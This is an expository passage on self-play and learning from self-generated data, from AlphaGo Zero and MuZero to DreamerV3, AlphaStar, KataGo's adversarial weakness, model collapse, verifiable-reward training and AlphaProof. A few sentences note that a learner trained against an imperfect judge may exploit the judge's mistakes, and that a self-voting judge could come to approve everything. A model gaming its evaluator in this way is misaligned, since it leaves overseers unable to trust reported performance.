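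Search still added a great deal of strength at the end of training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final network scored 3,055 when it played its highest-rated move without searching and 5,185 with search. With that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had first learned from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

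To isolate the effect of human data, the team trained an identical network to predict expert moves from a database of human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

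### Chess, Atari and Minecraft

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, training a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero did not, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it was slightly stronger at Go.

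AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out the board after each imagined move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), had to learn a substitute for those rules. Its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, then predicts how an action would change those numbers, what reward would follow and which action to consider next. Training corrects these predictions against what happened in real games. The model never has to redraw the board, so it can leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice of move. MuZero was superhuman at all three board games and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, whose rules it was never given. But it still practised in software that enforced the rules, listed the legal moves and determined the winner.

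Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a world model. It alternates between acting in its environment and practising on short sequences that the world model generates. It has no opponent, so this is not self-play. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports using the same settings for more than 150 tasks. The best known is finding a diamond in *Minecraft*, a video game set in a randomly generated world, where the player has to gather wood, make tools, mine iron and dig deep underground.

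In each of ten training runs, DreamerV3 found a diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, the equivalent of nearly 2,800 full-length games. Three other learning methods got no further than an iron pickaxe. An earlier OpenAI system had found diamonds after studying recordings of human players, using 720 graphics processors for nine days. DreamerV3 used no recordings and ran on one processor for the same length of time.

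Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* explains that DreamerV3 got a reward for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond, which made exploration manageable. The researchers also made blocks break faster and let the program craft an object with a single action. Even then, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out, it finds diamonds only occasionally, whereas an expert needs 20 to 30 minutes. A successor, Dreamer 4, uses an ordinary mouse and keyboard. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to reach diamonds without practising in the game, but it built its world model from recordings of people playing, so unlike DreamerV3 it relied on human data.

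### The conditions for self-play

Board games offer a learner four things rarely found together elsewhere: an exact simulator that takes little compute to run, an unambiguous final score, unlimited restarts, and an opponent that is always at the right level. *StarCraft II*, a war game played in real time, is a good test of how much these matter. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its developers had to change the AlphaGo Zero method considerably.

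Two people playing one game an hour without a break would need about 560 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run. A simulator must therefore be fast, and it must also be exact if the program uses it to look ahead. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 61% chance of predicting 50 in a row correctly. *StarCraft* is software, so a program can play it many times, but planning is much harder than in Go. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 362 in Go, and cannot see most of the opponent's forces. AlphaStar chose its actions without a tree search, so it had no search-improved moves to learn from.

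Even in Go, the scoring rules that people use don't give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a stricter version designed for computers. Essays and business plans have no equivalent scoring rules, and a program that trains against an imperfect judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*StarCraft* has a clear winner, but only after thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a player that fights well with ground forces and has never used aircraft. Its first clumsy attempts with aircraft will make it lose more often, so trial and error steers it back to the ground. To get round this, they started every agent by training it to imitate human games, and during reinforcement learning they penalised it for drifting too far from human play. In a smaller experiment with one map and one pairing of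 armies, they measured how much each use of human data contributed:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never does anything scores 0, and the easiest opponent supplied with the game scores 418. Self-play without human data never reached 418, though the runs were fairly short and a longer one might have done better. OpenAI's program for *Dota 2*, another real-time game with hidden information, beat the world champions in 2019 without studying human games. However, its engineers designed rewards for intermediate achievements such as earning gold, and they restricted the choice of characters.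 In both games, the final result came too late to guide learning on its own, so people supplied additional guidance.

Restarts are easy to overlook because they take no effort in software. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games and begin each new one with an empty board, DreamerV3 got a new world every 30 minutes, and *StarCraft* restarts just as easily. Robots are harder to restart, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* gives this as one reason why letting partly trained robots learn by trial and error is often impractical. Somebody has to put the objects back, keep the robot from causing damage and work out its reward as it acts.

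A learner gets more information from a game against an equal opponent. The result of an even match carries one bit of information, but if one side wins 999 games in 1,000, each result carries about a hundredth of a bit on average. Self-play provides an equal opponent automatically, but a learner that gets better at beating its current self may not get better against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays the best reply to its latest self will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning each time without improving overall. *StarCraft* has many such cycles. Vinyals and colleagues found that an agent trained only against its current self had a good Elo rating, 1,519, but on average won only 46% of games against the past version it found hardest to beat. Mixing in games against past versions raised this to 71%.

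For the full system, they built a league of almost 900 players over 44 days. It included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. So people had to design even the supply of opponents, which self-play provides automatically in Go.

### How much was built in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, writes the cognition of any agent as

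$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate ways of representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except $e$. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal more:

- tree search, which the programmers wrote and the program did not learn;
- convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detectors all over the board;
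- the rules of Go and the shape of the board;
- the board's symmetries.

The AlphaGo Zero team had itself listed the rules, the shape and the symmetries, so Marcus's argument is about what these facts imply, not whether they are true. An earlier DeepMind program had learned Atari games from the screen and the score, without tree search or rules. Marcus assumes that this program could not have mastered Go. He also suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried this and did not report the failure. If he is right that it would have failed, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to the extra structure. He concludes that AlphaGo Zero illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

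MuZero is the best test of this argument, because it removed some of that structure. It searched without the rules and used the same algorithm for board games and Atari games. Marcus had expected a program for both to need more innate machinery than either of its predecessors. He was partly right, since MuZero kept the tree search that the Atari program had lacked. But tree search is a general method, and the knowledge MuZero dropped was specific to particular games. AlphaZero had already shown that the symmetries were unnecessary. DreamerV3 goes further in one respect, because it chooses its actions in play without any tree search, though nobody has shown that it could master Go that way.

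These results count against Marcus's suggestion that different tasks will each need their own innate machinery, at least within games, but they support his narrower claim that a learner must start with something. They don't address his point about flexibility. A person who knows Go can try to lose on purpose or pick up a related game in minutes, whereas MuZero learned each game from scratch. Marcus also warned that machinery that is enough for one category of task may not be enough for others, and these results cover only games.

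### Beating KataGo

AlphaGo Zero's designers reported that its training ran smoothly, without the cycles and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. But KataGo, a later, freely available program trained mainly by self-play, had a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

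The adversary's main trick is to let KataGo form a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human players can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, won 14 of 15 games this way. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

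KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this only partly helped. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, and another adversary, using a larger ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version. In those games KataGo looked ahead 65,536 times per move, about 40 times as often as AlphaGo Zero did in training. The researchers also tried training attackers and defenders in alternating rounds, and replacing the convolutional network with a different design. Neither defence held against a newly trained adversary, so convolution cannot fully explain the weakness.

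A likelier cause is that strong players rarely build such rings, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them. An Elo rating would not reveal this weakness, because it averages over the opponents a program actually plays. KataGo evaluates surrounded groups correctly in almost every ordinary game, but a person who understood when a group is in danger would apply that understanding to rings too.

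In KataGo's defence, the adversary could practise indefinitely against an opponent that was unable to learn, a test no human champion has ever faced. People have blind spots too, but a champion who lost to the same trick several times would probably work out what was wrong, while KataGo stayed vulnerable to variations of the adversary's trick through more than one round of retraining. AlphaStar may have had similar weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues kept its identity secret during its games against the public, and they acknowledge that these games did not test whether people could have learned to exploit it.

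## Language models that learn from their own output

AlphaGo Zero could make more training data by playing another game, but language models learn mostly from text that people have written, which is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that the web pages in Google's index contain about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as much. Perhaps 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but a model can usefully train on the same text several times, so the supply is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest training sets held between 10 and 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to about 330 trillion in four years. The median forecast for when a model will use the whole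 supply is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

These dates come from a 2024 revision. The first version, two years earlier, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as books and encyclopedias.

Paying people to write more would not help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks might postpone the limit by a year and a half, but using them would seriously breach privacy. Models write far more cheaply than people. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

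Outsiders know only part of how developers have responded to the shortage of training data, because most large companies keep their data secret. Alibaba has been more open than most. It reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, some of which earlier Qwen models had written in the style of textbooks and exercises. Developers have also put more effort into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage may be a fairly minor obstacle if models can train on data they generate by acting, in simulations and in the real world. That depends on whether a model can learn anything from its own output.

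### Model collapse

The simplest approach is to train each new model on text that the previous one wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tried this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline model collapse.

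A bell curve can collapse in the same way. Suppose that the first generation fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements by calculating their average and their variance, a measure of how widely they spread. The second generation draws 100 values from that curve and fits a new curve to them, and so on. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so each fit keeps on average only 99% of the variance. After $t$ generations, the expected share of the original variance is

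$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^t,$$

which is about 37% after 100 generations. A few lucky runs pull that average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. Rare values disappear first. A value more than three standard deviations from the average turns up about once in 370 draws, so roughly three samples in four contain none, and the next curve then has little evidence that such values exist.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this procedure unnecessarily throws away the original data. When they kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, their models did not collapse. In the bell-curve example, the second generation would fit its curve to 200 values, the third to 300, and so on. The average loss of variance would be 1/100 in the first generation, 1/400 in the second and 1/900 in the third, and the losses would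 never add up to more than 1.7%. The web is closer to this case, because machine-written pages are mostly added to human ones instead of replacing them.

Keeping the original data only stops a model from getting worse, while checking its output can make it better than its sources. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum right 20% of the time. If it trains on all its answers, 80% of its training examples will be wrong. If a program first discards the wrong answers, the remaining examples will all be correct, and a model that trains on them should do better than 20%. The extra information comes from the checker, just as it came from the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero, since the rules determined who won each game. Villalobos and colleagues find training on model-written data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easy.

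In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) go further and argue that developers are running short of independent checks on whether text is true, rather than of text itself. Both work for Alibaba, and the checks they recommend come largely from online commerce, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Their argument doesn't depend on using commercial checks, though, and it fits the bell-curve example, where no number of fresh samples could restore the lost variance.

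### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Any procedure that decides whether an answer is correct is a verifier. It might be a proof checker, a set of software tests, or a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. In a common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, attempt $i$ gets the weight

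$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, its weight is 2.65, so a rare success has more effect than a common one.

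If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. This is the exploration problem again, and pre-training largely determines how serious it is.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning of this kind to train R1-Zero, which it announced in January 2025. Developers had usually first trained a model to imitate worked solutions, many of them written by people, but DeepSeek skipped that stage. It rewarded R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for following the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work, which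 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as spontaneous self-reflection. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek included some worked examples when it trained R1, the model it intended for general use.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training taught it language and a great deal of mathematics, and gave it the 15.6% accuracy that let it earn rewards from the start. Its habit of rechecking may also have come from pre-training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that trace such behaviour to the base model, meaning a model that has had only pre-training. People also supplied the problems R1-Zero was trained on and their answers.

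*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that sets its own problems. The model writes a short program and chooses an input, and a code executor runs the program to find the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that the input 3 gives 7. The model can make three kinds of task from this:

- predict the output, given the program and the input 3;
- find an input that gives 7, given the program;
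- write the program, given several pairs of inputs and outputs.

The executor can check an answer to any of them. The same model then tries to solve the tasks and learns from the results.

It also has to learn which tasks are worth setting. If it earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it would set impossible tasks, and if it earned one whenever the solver succeeded, it would set trivial ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give a general form of the usual compromise:

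$$\text{reward for the task} = p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the solver gets right half the time earns 0.25, one that it gets right 90% of the time earns 0.09, and one that it always or never gets right earns nothing. Absolute Zero uses a slightly different formula, which also gives no reward at the two extremes.

The model trained only on programming tasks, but it also got better at mathematics. Its average score on a set of maths tests rose by 10.9 points when it started from a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and by 15.2 when it started from one with extra training in code. Both starting models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it code and mathematics, and without this they could hardly have written a valid program. The "zero" in the name therefore refers only to the second stage of training. Even in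 that stage, people chose the programming language, the three kinds of task and the formula for the rewards. In the terms used for the noughts-and-crosses programs, neither R1-Zero nor Absolute Zero learned without human data.

### New abilities or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is

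$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. On average, it solves 5% of the problems with one attempt and 99.4% with 100. After tuning, the model solves 80% of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest, so it scores 72% with one attempt and 80% with 100. The tuned model is far more useful, but the base model overtakes it at 32 attempts. In this example, tuning has made the model more reliable on most problems but unable to solve the rest.

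Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with tuned versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The tuned versions did better with one attempt at each problem but worse with many. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, longer training raised the score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the score with 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their tuned versions could solve.

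With so many attempts, a model may get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems. It had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hard school-level problems that it got right, and to 5 of 6 from AIME. They also found that learning from a teacher model does expand what a model can solve. A small model trained to imitate worked solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

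ProRL, a 2025 study of much longer training, found evidence on the other side. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those it had trained on, but stopped growing on others. The disagreement may partly reflect the length of training and how well the base model already knew the subject. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short period of training mostly taught a small model to present its answers in the right format. A further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored format. The same study looked at 29 school-level problems that the tuned model got right and the base model got wrong in its single most likely answer. With 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. These were easy problems, so the result is weak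 evidence about problems at the edge of what a model can do.

Other work from 2025 also suggests that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen model rewards at random, and its score on a standard maths test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model had already learned. Models from two other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, which is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that use only Qwen models.

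The most detailed study of 2026 used Qwen too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters 120 AIME problems, before and after reinforcement learning. They also built a hybrid of the two versions. At each token, the hybrid checks which continuation each version thinks most likely. If they differ, it takes the tuned version's choice, and otherwise it lets the base model write. The percentage of problems solved was:

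| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model again caught up, though only at 256 attempts. This result needs careful interpretation because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would find the right answer to about 23% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues marked only the final answers, so lucky guesses counted, which favoured the base model because it gave a wider variety of answers.

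The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the tuned version, but in the main experiment it achieved 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. The tuned version began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model do the same produced 35% of the improvement. The tuned version also wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, usually before checking something. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at set points, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. In another test with a looser rule, all 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong. The tuned model had learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

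At 256 attempts, the hybrid beat the tuned model by a statistically reliable margin, though its lead over the base model could be chance. So the tuned model's choices can help with problems that the tuned model does not solve on its own. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created new ways of reasoning. The hybrid combines two models, and no limited number of attempts can show everything a model might do.

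Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in an unlimited number of attempts. Training then adds a new ability only if it lets the model solve a problem outside its original boundary. This is a very strict test, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, including correct proofs that it could produce only by chance. By the same standard, AlphaGo Zero gained no new ability from training, because an untrained program that picks legal moves at random would eventually play a perfect game.

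Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by using numbers of attempts that a laboratory can feasibly run, but reliability is still hard to separate from ability on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but in practice it can now complete a task that it could not complete before.

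The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the sceptical view. In small models and fairly short training runs, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and it can narrow the range of problems a model solves. These results do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, and it is uncertain how far they apply to the much larger models that have recently produced new mathematical proofs.

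### Self-training over many rounds

A system that learned alone would have to keep improving long after its first gains. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known attempt. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each problem several times and treats its most common answer as correct, whereas Absolute Zero uses an outside checker. The challenger earns the most reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on those problems, and the two copies continue to take turns training.

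Voting works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Suppose the right answer is 15, and the solver gives 15 in 30% of its attempts and 12 in 40%. 12 will win a vote over many attempts, and training will make it more common. Wrong answers are more likely to win as the problems get harder. In R-Zero, the share of voted answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Yang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a model used to judge answers was trained only on its own votes and could end up approving everything. The remedy was to check it against questions whose answers a fixed rule could verify.

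Later systems have had mixed results:

- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. Both its models reached a peak within about 50 training steps. In a later round the smaller one improved by 2.2%, while the score of the larger one slipped from 0.372 to 0.360.
- *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models on images that they generate by writing code. Its average score on visual maths rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and accuracy was still improving in the fifth, when the experiment ended.
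- *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about satellite images without human labels. It improved for six rounds, but by the sixth the gains had nearly stopped.

Five or six rounds are few compared with AlphaGo Zero's millions of games, so MM-Zero's continued progress doesn't show that the process can go on indefinitely. Wrong votes explain some of the plateaus, but a system with a perfect checker could stall too. If the tasks become too easy or too hard, every attempt at a given task gets the same reward, so training has no effect. The tasks may also become repetitive. Yang and colleagues note that models left to invent their own problems tend to reuse ideas they already know.

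Outside material can help with this. Some systems have the challenger base its problems on documents, which contain ideas it might not have thought of. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty problems from both people and the challenger. Its larger model scored 3 points higher than R-Zero on mathematics. RemoteZero's developers tested the effect of new material by doubling the pool of questions at each stage instead of reusing the same ones. The model kept improving, which suggests that it had stalled because it had too few new questions, not because it could no longer learn.

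## Goals, tasks and checks that people still supply

RemoteZero's developers had to keep adding new questions, and people wrote Absolute Zero's reward formula. Roitblat argues that no system with this much human help can be generally intelligent.

*Building artificial intelligence*, a 2021 reply in TechTalks to *Reward is enough*, calls that paper's hypothesis circular and argues that reward can only select among actions a learner can already take. A mouse in a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be, because mice can't fly. A machine gets its possible actions from its designers. AlphaZero didn't have to learn that players take turns, or that they don't stack the stones in piles, because legal moves were the only actions available to it.

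Selecting from a fixed list limits a learner less than it seems to, because small, general actions can be combined into large new ones. AlphaGo Zero chose every move from a fixed list, yet it combined moves into variations that were new to professionals. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, and a long enough series of tokens can spell out any computer program. The learner still needs some way of finding out which combinations are good.

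### Anthropogenic debt

In his 2025 paper, Roitblat called the human contribution "anthropogenic debt", which a machine would have to overcome to be generally intelligent. He starts from a formula by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos:

$$\text{learning} = \text{representation} + \text{evaluation} + \text{optimisation}$$

According to Roitblat, people supply the representation and the evaluation, and the machine only optimises. Representation is the form in which a program receives a problem and expresses possible solutions. Evaluation measures how good a solution is, and optimisation is the search for a solution that scores well. Roitblat compares the machine to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and then walks across the line.

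This arrangement suits what the AI pioneer Herbert Simon called well-structured problems, which have a definite starting point, a set of permitted moves and a test for success. Chess is one, but protecting Venice from flooding isn't, because somebody first has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers across the entrance to the lagoon or try to slow climate change.

Roitblat also thinks that gradual improvement can't solve problems that need an insight. In his example, two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. A person could spend years trying arrangements. But each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

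He wrote that the models of the time could repeat such a solution from the web, but could not solve an insight problem that people hadn't already solved. That claim now looks outdated. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system generated in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. The system couldn't have copied proofs of new results from the web.

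Roitblat also understates how much the machine contributes to representation. People decide how to divide text into tokens, but a network develops its own internal features during training. His argument about evaluation is stronger.

### Who decided what in one training run

In one example, described in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a language model to work with long documents and scored its answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer.

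| | Decisions by the researchers | Work by software |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 tasks for the first round and 865 others for the later ones, spread evenly over ten subject areas | Writing eight answers per task in the later rounds |
| Environment | How much text the model could use, and a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer | Running the model |
| Reward | The weight of each level of importance, the penalties and the choice of judge | Deciding whether an answer meets each criterion (GPT-5.4 Mini) |
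| Stopping point | Three rounds, with the third repeating the second round's tasks | None |

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a common formula for turning a judge's verdicts into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ applies to the answer and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for mistakes. Suppose a rubric has three good points, with the weights 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 that the long-document researchers used, and one mistake with a weight of −0.6. An answer that makes the first and third points earns 1.3/1.9, or 0.68. If it also makes the mistake, it earns 0.37.

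Here one model helped evaluate another, so the software did more than optimise. People still decided what the judging model should look for and how much each point was worth. Such decisions can cover many tasks. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), people wrote general principles for rubrics, along with priorities and reward rules, and a language model applied them to each task.

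People also decide when to stop training. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, found that ending one of the training stages early improved the results. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they also inspected each version with "vibe-tests", informal checks of how the model behaved.

Roitblat's standard may be too strict for a single system. Schools also give children problems, notation and grades, and nobody concludes from this that children lack general intelligence. People together invented the schools, the notation and the exams, so a fairer question is whether AI systems together could invent equivalents without people.

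### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues use the name "Evaluation Problem" for the difficulty of providing feedback for a system that is to keep improving past human level. The feedback would have to be:

- dense, so that the learner gets a useful score often;
- general, so that a higher score means more intelligence and not just more skill at one task;
- valid above human level, so that it still separates better from worse when no person can.

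Existing forms of feedback are each limited in scope, difficulty or supply. A program can mark millions of sums, including ones too hard for any person, but arithmetic is a narrow skill. Human ratings can cover almost any subject, but a person can't reliably rank two arguments that are too hard for them to follow. Scientific progress is a general goal that isn't limited to human ability, but discoveries are rare and their value may take years to become clear.

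Tests also stop being useful once models can solve nearly all of their problems, as happened with ARC-AGI-1. Genewein and colleagues suggest having software generate new tests, for example by pairing a program that sets problems with one that solves them. They also suggest open-ended goals such as scientific progress, although feedback would be slow and noisy. In their view, nobody knows how to build a practical set of tests for general intelligence above human level.

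### AlphaProof and exact checking

Mathematics comes closest to having an exact check. Lean is a program in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and its core verifies every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in Lean. AlphaProof combines a neural network with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's.

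AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs. The next stage, reinforcement learning, required a supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting point like the empty board in Go. The researchers took about a million problems in ordinary language and used a version of Google's Gemini model to turn them into about 80 million formal statements. Some of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

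AlphaProof's designers set a reward of −1 for each step of a proof, which favours short proofs. When a proof split into separate parts, they counted only the longest part. Splitting a ten-step problem into two parts of five steps therefore scores −5, while splitting it into three and seven scores −7. This rule encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly, whereas counting every step would give −10 for either split.

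At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, which is in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its problems, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

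AlphaProof solved them by generating simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of each problem and training on those. It solved 43.7% of a set of past Olympiad problems after searching for 12 hours per problem on one of Google's specialised chips. With the extra training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3%.

Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the examiner intended. For the Olympiad, experts wrote the formal statements by hand. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, and they call mathematical taste an open research question.

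### Finding an answer and checking it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, a person might try dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on), and would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. In 2020 researchers factorised a 250-digit number, using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Any laptop can check the result in a fraction of a second.

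Anyone can write a ten-year economic forecast in a minute, but it takes ten years to find out whether it was right. The effects of a policy are even harder to check, because a government that cuts a tax can't rerun the decade without the cut. With matters of taste, such as the quality of a novel, there may be no later event that settles the question.

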